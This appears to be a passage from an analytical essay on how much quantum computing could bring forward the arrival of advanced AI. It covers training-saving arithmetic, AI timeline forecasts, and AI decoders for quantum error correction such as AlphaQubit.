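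The views of Penrose, Hameroff and Bandyopadhyay's group imply that advanced AI can't arrive until someone builds a kind of machine that nobody yet knows how to build. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that classical systems have already proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. Dettmers's date of 2035 to 2037 depended on a quantum algorithm for AI that nobody has found, and AI has advanced rapidly without one.

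The proofs about memory and quantum data establish a need for quantum computing, but only for certain streaming tasks and certain measurements. An AI system could outperform people in science, engineering and business without performing those tasks or measurements.

### Quantum computing as extra computing power

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, argued that AI researchers can think of a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator" that would run some known algorithms faster but wouldn't supply new ideas about how to build intelligence. They expected a compute overhang, a surplus of computing power that existing methods can use at once, but no comparable surplus of insight.

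Sevilla and Moreno reasoned from the history of research. Researchers usually begin by stating a problem precisely, then find a solution in theory, then write an inefficient program, and finally write a practical one. Quantum algorithms had so far helped only with problems already stated precisely. They were mainly interested in alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but they thought the same reasoning applied to making AI more capable.

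Sevilla's longer report on quantum computing gives reasons for and against expecting a large effect on AI. Extra computing power can matter a great deal, since parallel chips arguably made the deep learning revolution possible. Quantum computers might also revive "dormant" methods, such as models that sample from complicated probability distributions and take too long to run on classical machines. But the brain doesn't seem to use quantum speed-ups, which suggests that they are hard to exploit or not very useful for general intelligence.

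Later work mostly supports the accelerator view. The quantum designs for transformers start from an ordinary trained network and are meant to run it faster. Work on the recommendation problem produced a new idea, but Tang turned it into a classical algorithm, so using it doesn't require a quantum computer.

The results on quantum data and memory fit this view less well, because extra computing power can't recover information that a measurement never captured or a small memory discarded. Sevilla and Moreno's rule that quantum computers are at most exponentially faster than classical ones assumes that both have the same data.

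Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more direct exception. A quantum computer can run any classical neural network, using a little more memory and only slightly more steps. Engineers could then add quantum gates that at first do nothing and train the enlarged network. If training works, the result should be at least as good as the original and might be much better, which would make it a new kind of model. But even the unchanged network would have to run on slow, expensive error-corrected qubits, and training the added gates could still run into barren plateaus. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this is far too demanding for today's machines.

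### Routes from quantum computing to AI progress

Faster training would affect the timing most directly, but the evidence that quantum computers can provide it is weak. Tomašev and colleagues know of no exponential speed-up from quantum linear algebra that holds from input to output on a specific problem. They are more hopeful about decoded quantum interferometry, a recent optimisation method that gives a speed-up on a polynomial-fitting problem related to machine learning. Nobody yet knows which other problems have a suitable structure, and Aaronson and Ambainis proved that very large savings in queries often depend on structure.

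They also suggest reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A game's rules may be short but take a lot of computation to play out, so a quantum computer would have little data to load for the amount of computing it did. This approach suits board games better than the tasks AI companies care about most. To practise programming in superposition, for example, a quantum computer would have to run the compiler and all the tests on error-corrected qubits.

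*Accelerating the drive towards energy-efficient generative AI with quantum computing algorithms* (2025) points out that smaller AI models would be easier to combine with quantum algorithms because there is less data to load. But smaller models also use less energy on ordinary chips, so there is less energy for quantum computing to save. The paper acknowledges that the energy efficiency of quantum computers is still under debate.

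Quantum computing might also change when advanced AI arrives by reducing the memory that AI needs. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a module of fewer than 300 logical qubits that sits beside a language model and records everything that passes through it. The module could answer only a limited number of questions, and only of certain kinds. A lasting memory would be valuable because present systems may learn too little from experience. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, Daniel Kokotajlo names continual learning as one of the two most plausible limitations of current methods.

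A language model that handles a thousand tokens a second, at four bytes each, gets through about 126 gigabytes a year, so a full year's record fits on a laptop. The bottleneck is learning the right lessons from that record, which a quantum memory doesn't solve.

Tomašev and colleagues think quantum computers may first have a real-world impact on AI by producing scientific training data. They also expect AI agents to use quantum computers as tools. This could make AI much better at designing molecules, but it is less clear that it would bring general intelligence closer. AI researchers mostly write code and run experiments on neural networks, and accurate energies for a catalyst don't help with either.

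Better chips would help with the whole workload. Sevilla and Moreno left open whether quantum simulations of materials might improve ordinary computers, and in the long run this may be the most important route. It is also slow, because someone has to find a promising material, learn to make it reliably, design chips around it and build or convert a factory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so chips that were twice as good would provide a gain equal to about nine months of growth at the current rate.

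### What a saving is worth in time

The value of using a quantum computer for part of an AI model's training would depend on how fast the computation needed for training is already falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated this rate by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to work out how much capability increases with extra computation. It attributed any further improvement among leading models to better methods. Its central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

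If a quantum computer removes a share p of the training workload at no cost, and the computation needed falls by a factor g each year, the saving is worth

log(1/(1 − p)) / log g

years of progress in methods. With p = 0.05 and g = 6, that is 0.0513/1.79, or 0.029 years:

| Share of training removed | Twofold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 days | 10 days | 6 days |
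| 50% | 12 months | 4.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 15 months | 9 months |

The estimate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues get about fourfold from the Llama 2 models and twentyfold from Llama 3.1, and their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Quantum computers can't remove more of the workload than the share they can speed up. If that share is 5%, even an infinite speed-up saves only 5% of the work. Bringing advanced AI forward by a full year at the sixfold annual rate would require removing five-sixths of the workload. Even 5% is generous at present, because no known quantum method speeds up the matrix multiplications.

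The figures in the table also overstate how much sooner advanced AI would arrive, because developers keep buying more chips as well as improving their methods. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. If methods improve sixfold a year, the combined gain is thirtyfold a year. At that rate, removing half the workload would bring a given capability forward by about 2.4 months, and removing 5% would bring it forward by about five and a half days.

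All of this assumes that the quantum computer is free, that it doesn't leave the other chips idle, and that training computation is what limits progress. Real quantum hardware would be expensive, so the true gain would be smaller. If data or good ideas were the bottleneck instead, the gain might be zero.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes a one-time saving. If quantum computers instead halved the remaining work every year, a sixfold yearly improvement would become twelvefold, and methods would advance about 39% faster for as long as that lasted. Savings could also speed up research. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), better algorithms come from experiments, which require computing power. Developers could use the saved computation to run more experiments, so the saving would have a larger effect than the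 table suggests.

The calculation relies on a percentage of the training workload, so it would fail if quantum hardware gave AI a general ability that no feasible amount of classical computing could match. The quantum advantages proved so far are for specialised tasks, and researchers have yet to connect any of them to general intelligence.

### Forecasts and quantum roadmaps

Leading forecasts of AI progress don't rely on quantum computers. One that is simple enough to check completely is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR. The model multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute", and assumes that AI can automate more of AI research as effective compute grows. None of its inputs concerns quantum hardware. They are the growth of computing power and of the workforce,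 the current pace of software improvement, and a few numbers for diminishing returns and the speed of automation.

This model could represent a quantum speed-up only as additional computing power, much as Sevilla and Moreno proposed. The model starts with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing fivefold, which multiply to thirteenfold. At that rate, an extra doubling of computing power equals a little over three months of combined growth.

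The AI Futures Project's main model is more detailed but depends on similar factors: computing power, human labour, automated coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Earlier models used the computing power of the human brain as their target. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), estimates of that target vary by orders of magnitude, and updated versions of these models give central estimates of about 2030. Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE also include hardware research, so they could account for better chips, whatever the source of the improvement.

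Forecasters may be overlooking something. The AI Futures Project says its model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which it expects to take longer than software research but thinks could matter within a year. Still, its recent changes of mind had nothing to do with quantum computers. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, began using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as evidence. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

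*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a researcher would be a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. If AI progress has doubled in speed, any work that quantum computers save would bring that date forward by only half as much time as before.

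Others expect advanced AI to take longer. Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also has a section on sceptics.

Quantum computers would have to develop very quickly to affect the earlier of these dates. Tomašev and colleagues think that early fault-tolerant machines "may only be a few years away". Diraq, which has one of the more ambitious plans, aims to have about 2,000 logical qubits in 2031. The physicist John Preskill was more cautious in 2019, saying that 30 years was "not an unrealistic timescale" for general applications.

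Classical computing capacity will keep growing in the meantime. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the new capacity added each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about a hundredfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2031. This may be too high, since Kwa's model assumes that growth slows after 2029. A hundred times as many processors would make the break-even running time for Grover's search a hundred times longer, so a quantum computer that could compete with today's chips could be uncompetitive by the time somebody builds it.

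### AI decoders for quantum error correction

AI is already helping quantum computing, most clearly in error correction. A quantum computer repeatedly checks small groups of neighbouring qubits, but different errors can produce the same pattern of failed checks. A classical program called a decoder therefore has to estimate whether the logical qubit has changed, and a better decoder makes the same hardware more reliable.

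Google's AlphaQubit is a transformer-based decoder. Its developers trained it first on simulated errors and then on data from the Sycamore chip, so it could learn the chip's particular faults. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) reports that AlphaQubit made fewer errors on Sycamore data than the two leading types of conventional decoder. Its logical error rate was 2.90% for a distance-3 code and 2.75% for a distance-5 code. The distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check detecting them.

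On Google's Sycamore processor, increasing the code distance from 3 to 5 reduced errors by a factor of only 1.06, because the qubits were barely good enough for error correction to help. On newer Google hardware, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports a factor of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with a good conventional decoder. By a rough calculation, using AlphaQubit instead of the conventional decoder would cut the physical qubits needed per logical qubit from about 1,500 to 1,300 for an error rate of one in a million. That saving is useful, but most of the improvement since Sycamore came from better qubits.

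The original AlphaQubit was also too slow. Superconducting chips finish a round of checks in about one microsecond, but AlphaQubit needed about 24 microseconds to process each round. Unprocessed results would pile up faster and faster until the calculation stalled. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) addresses this by training a network to decode separate stretches of the record of checks at the same time.

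Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, present AlphaQubit 2. They tested it mostly in simulation, with a physical error rate of 0.15% that assumes better hardware than today's:

| Version | Distance | Logical errors per round | Fast enough for superconducting chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | No |
| Full | 11 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
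| Real-time | 11 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

Breaking a 2,048-bit encryption key requires an error rate below about 10⁻¹⁰. AlphaQubit 2 reaches that accuracy at distance 23 and the necessary speed at distance 11, but it has not yet achieved both at once. Machines made of atoms or ions take about a thousandth of a second per round, so the full version of AlphaQubit 2 is already fast enough for them.

AlphaQubit 2 also works on colour codes, which may need fewer physical qubits and make some logical operations easier. Until now, engineers had no decoder for colour codes that was fast, accurate and able to handle large codes. The real-time version keeps up with a superconducting chip up to distance 9. Giving engineers a practical choice of codes could matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

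### AI for codes, control and algorithms

AI can also search for new codes. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Madelyn Cain and co-workers as an example of AI agents helping to design efficient codes. According to its title, Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 atomic qubits. Common estimates for superconducting machines are closer to a million. The two kinds of machine run at very different speeds, so their qubit counts aren't directly comparable, but needing far fewer qubits would bring useful machines much closer.

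Qubit control is another promising area. Engineers steer qubits with laser or microwave pulses, and the best settings drift over time. Learning programs can now adjust these settings during a calculation, using the results of the error checks as feedback. Better control reduces physical errors, and error correction amplifies the benefit. In the surface code, the usual error-correcting code for superconducting chips, the logical error rate at distance 23 scales roughly as the twelfth power of the physical error rate, so reducing physical errors by 10% reduces logical errors by about 72%.

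Tomašev and colleagues hope that AI can find uses for existing quantum algorithms. Matching an algorithm to a practical problem takes expertise in both quantum computing and the problem's own field, and a promising match often fails because of a detail such as loading the data. An AI system with broad knowledge could check far more candidates than a small group of specialists.

Some early evidence suggests that AI agents can speed up work on quantum applications. In an interview in *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?* (Koetsier, 2026), Mykola Maksymenko, technology chief of the quantum software company Haiqu, says that agents helped him reproduce results from a three-year genomics project in a couple of days. The work involved loading a genome onto a quantum computer and tracing small mutations in it. He calls the process self-accelerating. But he has a commercial interest in quantum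 computing, and reproducing a result that others have announced is easier than obtaining it first. Loading a genome also doesn't show that the quantum computer did anything useful with it.

AI also improves the classical methods that compete with quantum computers. Physicists train neural networks to calculate the amplitudes of many-particle quantum systems, a method called neural quantum states. Training lowers the energy of the state the network represents, which can never fall below the true ground-state energy. This is still difficult for large, strongly correlated systems, but each improvement lets classical computers handle problems that people had hoped to leave to quantum ones. AI has also produced mathematical proofs of both quantum advantages and limits on them.

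### The case for mutual acceleration

Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI and quantum computing could speed up each other's development. AI would help engineers build fault-tolerant quantum computers sooner. Those machines would produce data that classical computers can't, and AI trained on the data would help design better quantum computers. For example, tiny defects in superconducting materials disturb qubits, and physicists still dispute where the defects come from. Accurate simulations might explain their origin, and manufacturers could then make qubits with fewer defects.

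This is a reasonable case, and the first half already has good evidence behind it. Johannes Bausch, one of the three authors, helped develop both versions of AlphaQubit, and all three work at Google. The second half is still a prediction. Bausch and his co-authors expect the cycle to begin with many-particle physics, chemistry and strategic games, which could greatly improve AI for science and the design of quantum computers. For general AI to arrive sooner, the cycle would also have to improve the methods or chips behind systems such as language models, which would take more steps.

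For now, AI mainly affects quantum computing rather than the other way around, and more capable AI would strengthen this effect. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) considers how much AI might speed up the development of code-breaking quantum computers by the end of 2028, compared with a baseline in which general AI contributes nothing. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, AI systems could be designing quantum computers before any quantum computer makes a noticeable difference to AI. Even very capable AI would need time to build and test the hardware.

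Quantum computing is more likely to affect when advanced AI arrives if AI progress slows. Kwa describes three conditions for progress to stall: growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design, and AI companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources. Quantum engineers would then have more time, and each reduction in the computation needed for training would bring the date forward by more. If that computation fell by only 1.5-fold a year, halving it would bring the date forward by about 20 months instead of 4.6. But someone would still have to find a quantum algorithm that halves it.
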